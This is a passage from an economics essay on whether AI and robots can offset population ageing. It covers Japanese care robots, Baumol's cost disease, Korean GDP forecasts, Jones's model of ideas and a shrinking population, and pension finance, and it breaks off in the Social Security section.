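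There is also evidence that AI can replace experience. In a study of 5,172 customer support agents by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, AI assistance raised the number of cases resolved by 15% on average, and less experienced workers gained most (cited in Lee and McKibbin, 2026, *Harnessing the Synergy of Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Human Capital Restructuring*). A customer support agent can learn much of the job from recorded answers, which is less true of a surgeon or a site manager. AI may therefore make up for missing experience in some occupations and make experience more valuable in others.

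AI could also ease the shortage by keeping older people in work. Pizzinelli and Tavares (2025), in *AI and the Future of Work in an Aging Economy*, found that older Americans are more likely than younger ones to hold jobs that AI would probably help them do. Many of these jobs let people work from home, which older workers value. But older people use AI less. In a 2024 survey cited by Lee and McKibbin, 34% of American workers under 40 used generative AI at work, compared with 17% of those aged 50 and over.

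### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

Elder care is the hardest case, because ageing increases the demand for care while reducing the number of people who can provide it. Some of the best evidence comes from Japan, where Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka collected data on which robots nursing homes use and for what tasks.

Care robots each do only part of a care worker's job. Monitoring robots use sensors to watch residents and alert staff, for example when somebody gets out of bed at night. Mobility robots help residents with daily physical activities, and other machines help staff lift people. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston found in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* that when a home adopted one type of robot, robots did more of the corresponding task and care workers spent more of their effort on "human touch" work.

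Japanese care homes with robots employed more people than those without. A simple comparison could overstate the effect of robots, because a growing home may both hire staff and buy robots. The researchers therefore used regional differences in robot subsidies, since a home in a region with generous subsidies is more likely to buy a robot for reasons unrelated to its own success. On this basis, adopting robots increased the number of care workers by 28%, nurses by 39% and total staff by about 26%, according to Stanford Report (2026). Homes also had less difficulty keeping their staff.

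These effects are surprisingly large. Stanford FSI's *Robot Adoption Brings Benefits to Japan’s Aging Society* reports that an earlier comparison by the same researchers found only 3% to 8% more staff in homes with robots. The larger figures are reliable only if subsidies affected staffing through robots alone. A region that pays for robots may also help its nursing homes to recruit, in which case part of the 26% would not be due to robots. All the additional staff were on flexible contracts, often part-time, so hours of care probably rose by less than the number of employees.

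If robots make care work less exhausting, they may ease a country's shortage of workers by attracting people who would otherwise not have a job, such as parents of young children or retired nurses. But if the new staff came from other nursing homes, the country has gained no carers. A study that compares homes with each other cannot easily distinguish between the two. Either way, the robots did not save labour in the usual sense, because homes did not look after their residents with fewer staff.

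The effect on pay is also ambiguous. In *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka found that the monthly wages of regular nurses fell in nursing homes that adopted robots. They suggest this was because the nurses had a lighter burden of care. Nurses might also have lost bargaining power as homes hired more part-time staff.

The evidence on quality of care is mostly encouraging. Homes with robots used physical restraints less often, and their residents had fewer pressure ulcers. According to I Advance Senior Care's *New Study Reveals Using Robots in Nursing Homes*, monitoring robots were most strongly linked to better care. Mobility robots, however, were linked to more falls. Lee and colleagues warn that frail residents can get into difficulty when they use new technology to move around more.

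The sample was small, and homes with robots also appeared to be better managed, which could explain some of the improvement in care. The surveys behind these quality results date from 2020 and 2022, so they cannot show what robots with current AI could do. In August 2026, Stanford Report was still describing robots as a way to keep staff and improve care, not as a way to run a nursing home with fewer people. A machine that could safely wash, dress and feed a frail person could replace carers instead of helping them.

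### Baumol's cost disease

If machines raise productivity in other industries but not in care, care becomes more expensive. William Baumol and William Bowen explained why in the 1960s, using the performing arts as their example. A string quartet needs as many musicians and takes as long to play as it did two centuries ago, but musicians' pay has to rise roughly in line with pay elsewhere, or they will take other jobs. Economists call the resulting rise in costs Baumol's cost disease.

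A small economy shows how it works. It has 100 workers, of whom 80 make goods in factories and 20 provide care. Each worker produces one unit a year and everybody earns the same wage, so a unit of care costs as much as a unit of goods. Now productivity in the factories doubles while a carer can still look after only as many people as before. Factory wages double, measured in goods, and carers' wages must double too. A unit of care therefore costs two units of goods. Suppose that people still want one unit of care for every four units of goods:

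| | Factory workers | Carers | Goods produced | Care provided | Price of care, in goods | Care's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 1 | 20% |
| Factory productivity doubles | 67 | 33 | 133 | 33 | 2 | 33% |
| It doubles again | 50 | 50 | 200 | 50 | 4 | 50% |

Care takes up a growing share of spending even though each carer does the same work as before. This does not make people poorer, because they keep getting more goods and more care. The economy can afford the care, which is expensive only because factories have become so productive. But the country needs far more carers than before, and somebody has to pay their wages.

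The result depends on how much care people want. If they wanted only the original 20 units, 20 carers would still be enough and care would stay at 20% of spending, although each unit would cost twice as much. Ageing increases the amount of care people need. If they come to need twice as much care relative to goods, half of all workers have to be carers after factory productivity has doubled once, rather than twice.

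Cost disease also slows growth. At the original prices, the first doubling of factory productivity raises total output by 67%, but the second raises it by only 50%, because fewer people work in factories by then. An AI breakthrough that transforms finance and software would likewise add less and less to total output as workers move into jobs that machines cannot do.

Baumol's argument depends on workers sharing in the factories' gains. If machines replaced factory workers and the owners kept the whole gain, wages would not rise. Care would stay cheap and nursing homes would find it easier to recruit, but only because workers would have no better-paid jobs to go to.

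### How much of the loss could AI make up?

Several groups of economists have estimated how far AI could offset ageing. News reports often repeat a forecast that AI would limit South Korea's loss of GDP from ageing to 5.9%. The figure comes from the model that Chang and colleagues used.

The researchers first estimated the loss without AI. Korea will have fewer workers, and more of them will be older people in part-time jobs. The researchers assumed that people of each age and sex would be as likely to work as they are now, and that labour's share of income would stay at 51.7%. On these assumptions, ageing cuts total output by 16.5% between 2023 and 2050, which implies that the amount of labour falls by about 30%. Global Issues' *South Korea's Rapid Aging Doesn't Have to Be Economic Destiny* (2025) says ageing lowers growth by 0.67 percentage points a year, which comes to almost exactly the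 same loss over 27 years.

They then added AI in three scenarios. AI replaces some workers in all of them. The scenarios differ in whether AI also helps workers to do their jobs better and whether it raises productivity across the whole economy:

| What AI does, besides replacing some workers | Gain in output from AI | Output in 2050 after ageing and AI (2023 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no AI) | 0% | 83.5 |
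| Raises productivity generally | 4.2% | 87.0 |
| Helps workers in some jobs | 8.4% | 90.5 |
| Both | 12.6% | 94.0 |

The right-hand column multiplies the two effects. The last row shows a loss of about 6%, which The Asia Business Daily's *AI Adoption, Which Jobs Become 'Winners'?* reports as 5.9%. That figure is the best of three outcomes, not a central forecast. With general productivity gains alone, Korea would still lose about 13%.

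The forecast leaves out all growth from other sources, such as investment and education, so it does not mean that Korea will be 6% poorer in 2050 than in 2023. Korea's economy grew by 3.3% a year between 2010 and 2019, and only a tenth of this came from additional labour, according to figures from RIETI, a Japanese research institute. The forecast is also for total output, and output per person would hold up better because Korea's population is shrinking.

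The size of the gain from AI is the most doubtful part. In Chang and colleagues' paper, AI raises total factor productivity by 1.1% to 3.2%. The ten-year estimates they cite for the United States range from about 0.5% (Acemoglu) to 9.2% (Briggs and Kodnani). AI has advanced a long way since those estimates were made in 2023 and 2024, so the higher ones are now more plausible.

However, the gains have been slow to show up in Korean output. Between 2017 and 2022, AI use had no significant effect on productivity across Korean firms as a whole, though it did at large, mature ones. More recently, the Bank of Korea found that generative AI had cut its users' working hours by 3.8%, or about an hour and a half a week. But the workers who saved more time did not produce more, according to Kim's *Bank of Korea report*. If workers had put all the saved time into production, productivity would have risen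 by about 1% between late 2022 and mid-2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Three Years After ChatGPT Launch*. That potential gain is about 0.4% a year, compared with an annual loss of 0.67% from ageing.

Lee and McKibbin are more hopeful about Asia as a whole. They conclude that ageing does not in itself lower living standards, and that countries can cushion its effects through lifelong training and widespread use of AI. The volume's chapter on Malaysia supports this with a model in which broad adoption of AI eventually raises investment and consumption enough to offset the effect of ageing on potential output. If Malaysia adopts AI later than other countries, its modelled output falls at first and then recovers gradually.

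The chapter on Korea assumes that AI raises the growth of total factor productivity by half a percentage point a year for fifty years. This is a rough midpoint of published estimates, which range from less than 0.1 points to more than 1. The gains would add up to about 14% by 2050, more than four times the productivity gain in Chang and colleagues' best scenario. Under this assumption, economic growth improves noticeably and public debt rises more slowly.

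Even so, the gain may not be enough to offset ageing. In the same model, Korea would grow 1.3 percentage points faster in 2040 if birth rates and life expectancy had stayed at their 1991 levels. The model probably exaggerates the effect of ageing, because everybody in it retires at 60, whereas more than half of Koreans in their late sixties have jobs. The gain also depends on where AI raises productivity. If this happens in the United States instead, Korean savers invest more there, and Korea grows slightly more slowly than it would without AI. Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026), in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, also expect the richer Asian economies to gain first.

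A third forecast is gloomier. Kuncz, Németh and Szabó-Bakos (2026), in *How demography shapes the macroeconomic returns to automation*, modelled five OECD countries up to 2075. Their firms produce output Y with this technology:

Y = a × K^α × H^μ × (ζM + L)^(1−α−μ)

K is ordinary capital such as buildings and assembly lines, H is the work of graduates, M is the number of robots and L is the work of non-graduates. The general level of technology is a, while α and μ set the importance of capital and of graduates. Robots and non-graduates appear in the same bracket because firms can freely swap one robot for ζ non-graduates. Another robot lowers the pay of non-graduates and, other things being equal, raises the pay of graduates.

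As the population ages, firms install more robots in all five countries. Income per person still falls in three of them:

| | Graduates, share of adults | Industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers | Income per person in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 55% | 1,012 | Falls |
| Australia | 51% | About 80 | Falls |
| Italy | 22% | 228 | Falls |
| Hungary | 30% | About 100 | Rises for a time |
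| Türkiye | 26% | Fewer than Hungary | Rises for a time |

Robots help most in Hungary and Türkiye because production there relies heavily on work that robots can do. Consumption also starts from a low level, so demand holds up better as people retire. Elsewhere, the supply of savings limits how much robots can help. Graduates do most of the saving that pays for robots, and their number falls as the population ages. Firms also buy many of the robots in place of other machines, so total capital grows by less than the investment in robots.

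Kuncz and colleagues get a worse result than the Korean forecasters largely because they assume that technology does not improve. Their model keeps a and ζ constant, so a robot in 2075 does no more than one in 2025. They find that more robots of the present kind would not be enough, but this result provides little evidence about what better robots could do.

Some of the model's other assumptions are hard to accept, such as that robots lose only 1% of their value a year and that countries cannot borrow from abroad to buy them. For Italy, the model sets μ at 0.06, which in a standard production function of this kind would mean that graduates earn 6% of national income. Since graduates make up 22% of Italian adults and earn 54% more than other workers, their true share is probably nearer 20%.

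Neither Kuncz and colleagues nor the Korea chapter separates care from the rest of the economy. In these models, the output gained when a bank needs fewer people counts the same as an extra hour of nursing. Cost disease and the mismatch between industries could therefore make the real offset smaller than forecast.

### Shortage and unemployment at the same time

The OECD expects its members to move from a shortage of jobs to a shortage of workers. But workforces shrink slowly. Even in Korea, the working-age population is set to fall by only about 1.4% a year between 2023 and 2050, according to RIETI. In most ageing countries the decline is around 1% a year or less, and governments can forecast it decades ahead.

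AI could remove jobs faster than the workforce shrinks. A workforce that shrinks by 1% a year falls from 100 people to about 90 in ten years. If AI removed 3% of jobs a year and no new ones appeared, only 74 jobs would be left for those 90 people. The country would then have mass unemployment even as its population declined. This is an extreme case, because new jobs normally do appear. Junior employment at companies that adopted AI has fallen by only about 0.6% a year over five years, no faster than many workforces will shrink. But for most of that period, the AI these companies adopted was much weaker than what they can buy now.

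A country can have both unemployed people and unfilled jobs even if the totals match, because the unemployed are often unable or unwilling to do the vacant jobs. Older workers find it particularly hard to move into new work. In American data from 2010 to 2019, Pizzinelli and Tavares found that unemployed young graduates took just under three months on average to find a job, while graduates aged 55 or over took about two months longer. Older people also changed occupation and industry less often.

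Chang and colleagues studied people in Korea who had lost jobs that AI could replace. Among those in mid-career, 31% found similar work within a year and 19% moved into jobs where AI is likely to help them. Older workers almost never found either kind of job, but a quarter of them found work that AI hardly affects, which is often manual. Some of these may be jobs that an ageing country needs to fill, but they can mean harder work and lower pay for a former office worker.

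Ageing may itself slow the adjustment. André and Schief point out that to benefit from AI, countries need workers to retrain and change jobs, and new companies to replace old ones. These changes may happen less often in an older society. Higher pay would draw more people into care work, but governments fund much of this care and would have to find the extra money.

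## Would fewer people mean fewer new ideas, and could AI supply them?

Living standards rise over the long run mainly because people find better ways of doing things. If populations shrink for generations, fewer people will be looking for them. Replacing retired welders or clerks with machines would keep production going, but it would not solve that problem.

### Ideas and the people who look for them

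Economists call ideas nonrival because one person's use of an idea doesn't stop others from using it, whereas an apple is gone once someone eats it. As Geruso and Spears point out, researchers in Japan worked out how to make efficient white LEDs, and people everywhere now use the invention without using it up.

A smaller population does not by itself lower output per person if technology stays the same. But if the world's population halved, there would probably be half as many researchers, and everyone would have fewer new ideas to use.

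The economist Charles Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth*, worked out where this leads. His central equation, slightly simplified, is:

g = L^λ / A^β

- g is the yearly growth rate of technology.
- L is the number of researchers. Jones lets everybody in his model have ideas while they work, which amounts to assuming that a constant share of people do research.
- A is the level of technology, which determines how much each person can produce.
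- λ (lambda) measures how much additional researchers add. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much growth. If it is 0.75, they produce only 68% more, because some of them duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 3, then once technology has doubled, it takes eight times as many researchers (2³) to keep it growing at the same rate.

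Jones's values for β, about 3 if λ is 1 and about 2 if λ is 0.75, come from a 2020 study he wrote with Nicholas Bloom and others. Computer chips are the best-known example of ideas becoming harder to find. Keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, according to *Pronatalism as Macroeconomic Policy*.

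When β is above zero, steady growth requires a growing number of researchers. With β at 3 and λ at 1, technology can keep growing by 2% a year only if research effort grows by 6% a year. Long-run growth in models of this type is therefore proportional to population growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) points out that human biology limits how fast a population can grow.

### How a shrinking population leads to a ceiling

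Suppose that the number of researchers shrinks at a constant rate η (eta). If L₀ is their present number, then after t years L = L₀ × e^(−ηt), where e is about 2.718. Since g is the yearly change in A divided by A, the central equation becomes:

A^(β−1) × dA/dt = L₀^λ × e^(−ληt)

Adding up both sides from now until year t gives:

(A^β − A₀^β) / β = L₀^λ × (1 − e^(−ληt)) / (λη)

A₀ is the present level of technology. The present growth rate, g₀, equals L₀^λ / A₀^β, so dividing by A₀^β and rearranging gives:

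A/A₀ = [1 + (βg₀ / λη) × (1 − e^(−ληt))]^(1/β)

As time passes, e^(−ληt) falls towards zero and technology approaches a ceiling, A*:

A*/A₀ = (1 + βg₀ / λη)^(1/β)

If β = 3, λ = 1, present growth is 2% and the population shrinks by 1% a year, the expression in brackets is 1 + 3 × 0.02 ÷ 0.01, or 7, and the cube root of 7 is about 1.9. Technology would never exceed about 1.9 times its present level, and output per person would also stop rising. Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet", because living standards stagnate while the population dwindles.

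| Years from now | People left | Technology if people decline by 1% a year (now = 1) | Technology if their number stays constant (now = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| 100 | 37% | 1.69 | 1.91 |
| 200 | 14% | 1.84 | 2.35 |
| In the very long run | None | 1.91 | No ceiling |

If research effort shrinks by 1% a year forever, all future research adds up to 100 years of work at the present level. When λ is 1, a constant number of researchers would therefore reach the ceiling of 1.91 after 100 years, and could then go past it.

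Population decline makes little difference in the first fifty years of this example. By the end of that period, growth slows to about 0.4% a year, but it would slow to 0.5% even with a constant population, because ideas get harder to find. The ceiling depends more on how quickly ideas get harder to find (β) than on how quickly the population shrinks. If the population shrinks by 0.5% a year instead of 1%, the ceiling rises from 1.9 to 2.4. If the population still shrinks by 1% a year but ideas do not get harder to find (β = 0), it rises from 1.9 to 7.4.

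Jones's own example starts from slower growth, of 1% a year. Income per person then stops rising at 60% to 90% above its present level, or at 2.7 times that level if β is zero. He writes that technology would take 85 to 133 years to get halfway to its ceiling, but his formula gives those figures for a population that shrinks by 0.5% a year. With the 1% annual population decline he uses to calculate incomes, the formula gives 49 to 73 years.

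### Which people, and how many of them do research?

Jones presents the Empty Planet as a possibility rather than a forecast. Because ideas cross borders, their supply depends on the combined population of all the countries that produce them, which may eventually include the whole world. The UN expects the world's population to grow until the mid-2080s. But its projections for China imply an average decline of about 1% a year until 2100, and China, Japan, South Korea and Germany do much of the world's research.

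This also explains how Jones can be right even if low birth rates raised productivity in the countries that had them. A comparison between countries cannot detect a loss they all share. If the world had fewer inventors, Japan and the United States would both grow more slowly, and the difference between their growth rates might not change.

A larger share of people could do research. Raising that share from one person in 100 to two would make up for about 70 years of population decline at 1% a year. There is plenty of unused talent. *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* quotes Jones asking how many gifted researchers the world has missed because China and India were poor and because women faced barriers to becoming inventors. But the share cannot rise forever. Geruso and Spears calculate that if half of a world of one billion people worked on innovation, they would still produce less than a tenth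 of what a world of ten billion would.

Education has a similar limit. Every child starts from scratch, so 16 years of schooling bring each generation to roughly the same level. For education to make up for a shrinking population, schooling would have to become more effective with each generation, and Jones sees no evidence of that.

Jones also modelled parents who choose how many children to have. They ignore the benefit that their children's ideas would bring to everybody else, so they have fewer children than would be best for society. A government could correct this with subsidies, but if it waits too long, even the best policy eventually leads to a shrinking population, because an additional child adds almost nothing to a large stock of knowledge. In his main example, it is too late once growth in technology falls below 0.1% a year, which takes about 260 years starting from 2% growth.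 Governments therefore have time, but they may lack the means, since Geruso and Spears report that no policy has ever achieved a lasting rise in birth rates to above the replacement level.

### AI as additional researchers

Jones mentions AI as one way living standards could keep growing while the population declines. In his equation, AI would add to research effort, L. If AI could do everything a researcher does, L would be the number of human researchers plus the number of AI researchers. Living standards could then keep growing however far the population fell, as long as the amount of AI kept growing. With β at 3 and λ at 1, a 6% yearly increase in research effort would sustain 2% growth in technology, whether people or AI did the research.

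AI also differs from human researchers because companies can invest in more data centres as the economy grows, whereas a richer economy does not automatically have more people. For this reason, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) concludes that making research rely more on capital could permanently raise the growth rate.

At present, AI does some of the work of research and people do the rest. A common way to model this is:

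research effort = L^(1−s) × M^s

M is the amount of AI research, and s is AI's weight, between 0 and 1. If s is 0.25, an increase of 1% in AI raises total research effort by 0.25%. When laboratories divide their budgets efficiently, s is also the share of research spending that goes to AI. If AI research grows at rate m, total effort keeps growing as long as:

s × m > (1 − s) × η

If the number of people falls by 1% a year and AI's share of research is 10%, AI research has to grow by more than 9% a year for total research to grow. If AI's share is 50%, growth above 1% a year is enough.

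Somebody has to pay for this AI, and a shrinking population may have less to spend. Suppose the world devotes a constant share of its total output to AI research, and that each year the same money buys q more of it. In Jones's model, total output is technology times people, so it grows at g − η, which makes m equal to g − η + q. The long-run growth rate of technology is then:

g = λ(sq − η) / (β − λs)

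Growth continues only if sq is greater than η. In other words, AI's share of research spending, multiplied by the rate at which AI gets cheaper, must exceed the rate at which the population shrinks. This sets a minimum for spending on AI. With η at 1% and q at 10%, more than a tenth of the research budget has to go to AI. The table uses the same β and λ as before:

| AI's share of research spending | Long-run growth if the same money buys 10% more AI each year | If it buys 30% more |
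|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 0.2% |
| 25% | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 5.6% |

These figures assume that AI gets cheaper at a constant rate. But cheaper AI is itself a result of research, which could slow down along with everything else. Suppose AI improves κ (kappa) times as fast as technology in general, so that q = κg. The minimum share then becomes:

s* = β / (λ(1 + κ))

If κ is 9, AI's minimum share of research spending is 3 ÷ 10, or 30%. Below that share, growth fades as the population declines. Above it, each advance funds enough additional AI to make the next one come faster, so growth accelerates if it starts fast enough to offset the population decline. With a share of 50%, the starting rate has to be above 0.5% a year. The minimum share depends heavily on κ, which is hard to measure. If κ is 2 instead of 9, even research done entirely by AI only just reaches the minimum.

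All these formulas assume that enough AI can make up for any loss of people, which is wrong if every project includes some tasks that need a person. For example, a project might need 100 hours of work, with 60 for reading, analysis and writing and 40 for experiments. If AI does the first 60 hours instantly, a researcher can complete two and a half times as many projects, but the 40 hours of experiments still need a person, however good the AI becomes. If the number of researchers then falls by 1% a year, the number of projects completed each year returns to its original level after 92 years. In Jones's model, a single gain of this size raises the ceiling on technology from 1.9 to 2.5 times the present level but does not remove it.

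### What AI has changed in research so far

AI models solved longstanding problems in mathematics in 2026. Yet the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) writes in *Claude-shaped science* that scientists who try the same models in their work often feel a disconnect between those results and their own experience. Mathematics is unusually favourable to AI because nearly all of the work is reasoning and a computer can check a formal proof. In most sciences, researchers have to test an idea in the real world to find out whether it is true.

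José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of bacteria spreads resistance to antibiotics. In 2024, before they had published the result, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, an AI agent. Within two days it gave him five possible explanations and ranked the team's hypothesis first, according to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*. Penadés could recognise the right answer because his team had already established it. A laboratory without that result would still have had to test the explanations, though it could have started with the right one and saved years.

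*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. In a 40-hour week, that is like having about 21% more researchers, if the hours gained are as productive as the rest. It would offset 19 years of population decline at 1% a year.

But experiments and checking then become the bottleneck. Many of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and they also reported spending a lot of time verifying what AI produced. Codreanu told Gamble (2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*) that the kinds of task AI may not yet do well still hold back discovery.

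Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions with the company's own models. Most use in the company's ordinary apps was for data analysis and writing. Scientists used AI much less to generate ideas and collect data, although the 528 researchers in an accompanying survey ranked these as the most important tasks, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026). Scientists hardly used AI for physical work.

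Anthropic's researchers also modelled how much AI could speed up research. In statistics and computer science, output would roughly double with AI's present abilities, and would rise as much as 15 or 16 times if AI did every non-physical step. These are scenarios based on assumptions, not forecasts. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry.

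Jones's formula gives a sense of what such gains would mean if all research shared in them:

| One-off increase in research output | Technology after 50 years (now = 1) | Ceiling (now = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Twofold | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Sixteenfold | 3.4 | 4.6 |

Even a sixteenfold one-time increase leaves a ceiling. But living standards more than three times as high within fifty years would give a world with a shrinking population a great deal of time to find another solution. A twofold increase has the same effect on the ceiling as halving the rate of population decline.

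People also remain closely involved in the tasks that AI does help with. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of their requests, and more often when a task needed greater expertise. Of those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. All three studies come from companies that sell AI, and time saved or messages sent are not the same as discoveries.

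AI may also change which ideas scientists pursue. Scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues reported a tilt towards safer questions. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) models how this could slow growth. In the model, new knowledge comes from combining existing ideas, and researchers choose how far apart those ideas are. As AI takes over more research tasks, researchers choose ideas that are closer together. Automation speeds up the growth of knowledge at first, but in the paper's simulation, automation beyond a certain level slows that growth. Schwartz had a milder version of this problem when he used Claude to look for uses of his calculation methods in other sciences. Many of the connections it found were correct but unremarkable until he worked with specialists who knew which questions mattered.

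Testing may limit discovery less than it seems to, because AI can help choose what to test. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) proposes selecting hypotheses by how plausible they are, how much they cost to examine and how much the result would reduce uncertainty. If better selection raises the share of a laboratory's experiments that succeed from one in ten to one in four, the laboratory makes two and a half times as many discoveries with the same staff. Robots could also take over some of the physical work. Clinical trials would still need patients, and enough time to see whether they recover.

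### Fewer customers

People contribute to progress as buyers as well as inventors. Many new products have large fixed costs. Developing a medicine, for example, costs the same whether a thousand patients use it or a million. Geruso and Spears argue that a larger population makes everyone better off partly because more people share such costs.

Acemoglu and Linn studied how drug development changed when the large American baby-boom generation reached middle age. A 1% larger market for a type of drug led to 4% more new drugs of that type. This is strong evidence that companies develop more products where they have more customers. It is weaker evidence about the total amount of innovation, because some companies may have switched from drugs for the young to drugs for the middle-aged. If the same ratio applied to medicine as a whole, a 20% smaller population would mean about 60% fewer new drugs,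 which is hard to believe. For several decades, ageing will also increase the number of old people, who need the most medicine.

The size of the market matters for Jones's argument too. In his model, people have ideas as a by-product of their work, so even a small population keeps producing some. In Paul Romer's 1990 growth model, however, research has to be profitable, and Jones notes that the incentive to do it disappears if the population is too small. A shrinking world might then stop advancing before it reached the ceiling Jones calculates.

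Richer buyers or cheaper research can replace some of the missing customers. Take a medicine that costs 1,000 million to develop and has 12 million potential buyers, each of whom brings in a profit of 100:

| | Buyers (millions) | Profit per buyer | Development cost (millions) | Gain or loss (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12 | 100 | 1,000 | +200 |
| A quarter fewer buyers | 9 | 100 | 1,000 | −100 |
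| Fewer but richer buyers | 9 | 120 | 1,000 | +80 |
| Fewer buyers, and AI cuts the cost of development | 9 | 100 | 800 | +100 |

The total market keeps growing as long as income per person rises faster than the population falls. In the worked example with 2% initial growth, that lasts only about 13 years, because growth slows to less than 1%. If AI kept technology growing by 2% while the population fell by 1%, the total market would still expand by about 1% a year. Companies could also find new customers among the many people in poor countries who cannot yet afford their products.

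Higher incomes help with some things more than others. A person who earns twice as much can pay more for a medicine or a video game, but does not have twice as many illnesses or twice as much free time. A bus service depends more on the number of passengers than on their incomes. Treatment for a rare disease needs enough patients for some doctors to specialise in it. Geruso and Spears give this as an example of what only a world with many people can offer.

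AI could reduce some fixed costs considerably, since most of the cost of developing software or designing a product is skilled work. If development costs fall by half, a company needs half as many buyers to break even. The savings would be smaller where most of the money goes on clinical trials, factories or railway lines.

The demand created by machines could also support innovation as the number of people falls. A company that runs data centres, for example, buys chips, cooling equipment and electricity, which can encourage innovation in all three. But such companies ultimately depend on people, or on governments acting for them, to buy what they sell. In a world with few people and many machines, chips might therefore improve quickly while nobody develops treatments for rarer diseases.

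## How much productivity growth would pay for pensions and public services?

When output grows, a country has more to share between workers and pensioners, whether people or machines produce the extra output. How much this helps depends on how wages, pensions and the cost of services change as output rises. In the simplest case, wages rise in line with productivity, instead of the gains going to the owners of machines.

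### How fast wages have to grow

In the earlier example of a country with 100 workers, a rise from 30 to 60 pensioners doubles the payroll tax to 30%, so workers keep 70% of their pay instead of 85%. They are no worse off if 70% of the new wage buys as much as 85% of the old one did:

new wage ÷ old wage = 0.85 ÷ 0.70 = 1.21

Wages therefore have to rise by about 21%, or about 0.65% a year if the number of pensioners doubles over 30 years. Pensions are still half the average wage, so they also rise by 21%, and the whole gain goes to pensioners.

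Most rich countries expect to do better than that. The actuaries of Social Security, the American public pension, assume that wages will grow 1.14 percentage points a year faster than prices. At that rate, wages in the example would be about 40% higher after 30 years, and take-home pay about 16% higher. Workers would lose more than half of their gain to ageing, but they would not be poorer.

Wages grow more slowly than productivity in these forecasts, even though workers' share of output stays the same. The Social Security Administration's *The Long-Range Economic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026) puts productivity growth at 1.63% a year. Most of the gap is due to measurement, because the consumer price index used to adjust wages rises faster than the price index for the whole economy. Employers also pay a growing part of compensation as benefits such as health insurance. If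 the same gap applied in the example, wage growth of 0.65% would require productivity growth of about 1.1%. US productivity grew 1.2% a year between 2007 and 2019, a weak period. In this example, a country could therefore afford twice as many pensioners with ordinary productivity growth and no AI boom.

A country with enough productivity growth to pay for pensions and public services might still fail to agree on the taxes. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that the median American income, after inflation, is more than 50% higher than it was half a century ago. Yet few Americans support higher taxes or lower benefits.

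### Pensions that follow wages or prices

As long as pensions rise with wages, growth makes the 30% tax easier to bear but does not reduce it. If pensions rise only with prices, they shrink relative to wages, and the tax rate falls.

The table shows the country after 30 years, when it has 60 pensioners. All amounts are adjusted for inflation. At the start, the average wage was 100, the pension was 50, the tax was 15% and take-home pay was 85.

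| Wage growth per year | Pensions rise with | Tax rate | Pension | Pension as a share of the average wage | Take-home pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Either | 30% | 50 | 50% | 70 |
| 1% | Wages | 30% | 67 | 50% | 94 |
| 1% | Prices | 22% | 50 | 37% | 105 |
| 2% | Wages | 30% | 91 | 50% | 127 |
| 2% | Prices | 17% | 50 | 28% | 151 |

With 2% growth and pensions that rise with prices, the tax rate falls almost to its original 15%. For it to fall all the way, wages would have to double, which takes growth of about 2.3% a year.

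Pensioners pay for this reduction. No pension buys less than before, but with 2% growth each pensioner receives 41 less than under wage indexation, and each worker keeps 24 more. The 60 pensioners' combined loss equals the 100 workers' combined gain, because indexation only divides a total that depends on growth.

A government may not be able to keep to such a rule for long. After 60 years of 2% growth, a pension that had followed prices would be worth 15% of the average wage. Voters who are retired or close to it would probably demand an increase long before then, and the tax rate would go up again.

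### What faster growth would do for Social Security

Social Security combines the two kinds of indexation. A new pensioner's benefit reflects the general rise in wages during their working life, but after that it rises only with prices. With wages growing at 1.14% a year, someone who has drawn a pension for 20 years receives about 20% less, relative to current wages, than when they retired. If wages grew by 1.74% a year, the gap would be 29%.

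Faster growth makes existing pensions cheaper relative to wages, but new pensions soon rise to reflect the higher wages. Pension costs then level off at a lower share of wages.

Social Security is short of money because the number of people drawing benefits is rising faster than the number of workers. The *2026 OASDI Trustees Report*, the official annual review of the programme's finances, reports 38 beneficiaries for every 100 workers in 2025 and projects 54 by 2085. The programme already spends more than it collects and covers the difference with reserves from earlier surpluses. The reserves for retirement pensions are projected to run out in 2032, when incoming taxes would cover 78% of promised benefits. If Congress merged them with the separate fund for disabled workers, the combined reserves would last until 2034. Taxes would then cover 83% of benefits, falling to 65% by 2100.

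A cut of this size would lower benefits for a typical worker retiring at 65 from 36% of their former earnings to about 29%, according to *Social Security's Financial Outlook* (Munnell 2026).

The Trustees project a 75-year shortfall of 4.42% of taxable payroll, which is the total of all wages subject to the payroll tax (earnings above $184,500 are exempt in 2026). Congress could keep the programme solvent until 2100 by immediately raising the tax from 12.4% to 16.65% or cutting all benefits by about a quarter. If workers bore the whole tax increase, their take-home pay would fall by about 4%, which is roughly four years of wage growth at the rate the Trustees expect. The United States can therefore afford its pensions by the test of living standards.

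Faster growth would not close the gap by itself. The Social Security Trustees tested three rates of wage growth after inflation and left their other assumptions unchanged:

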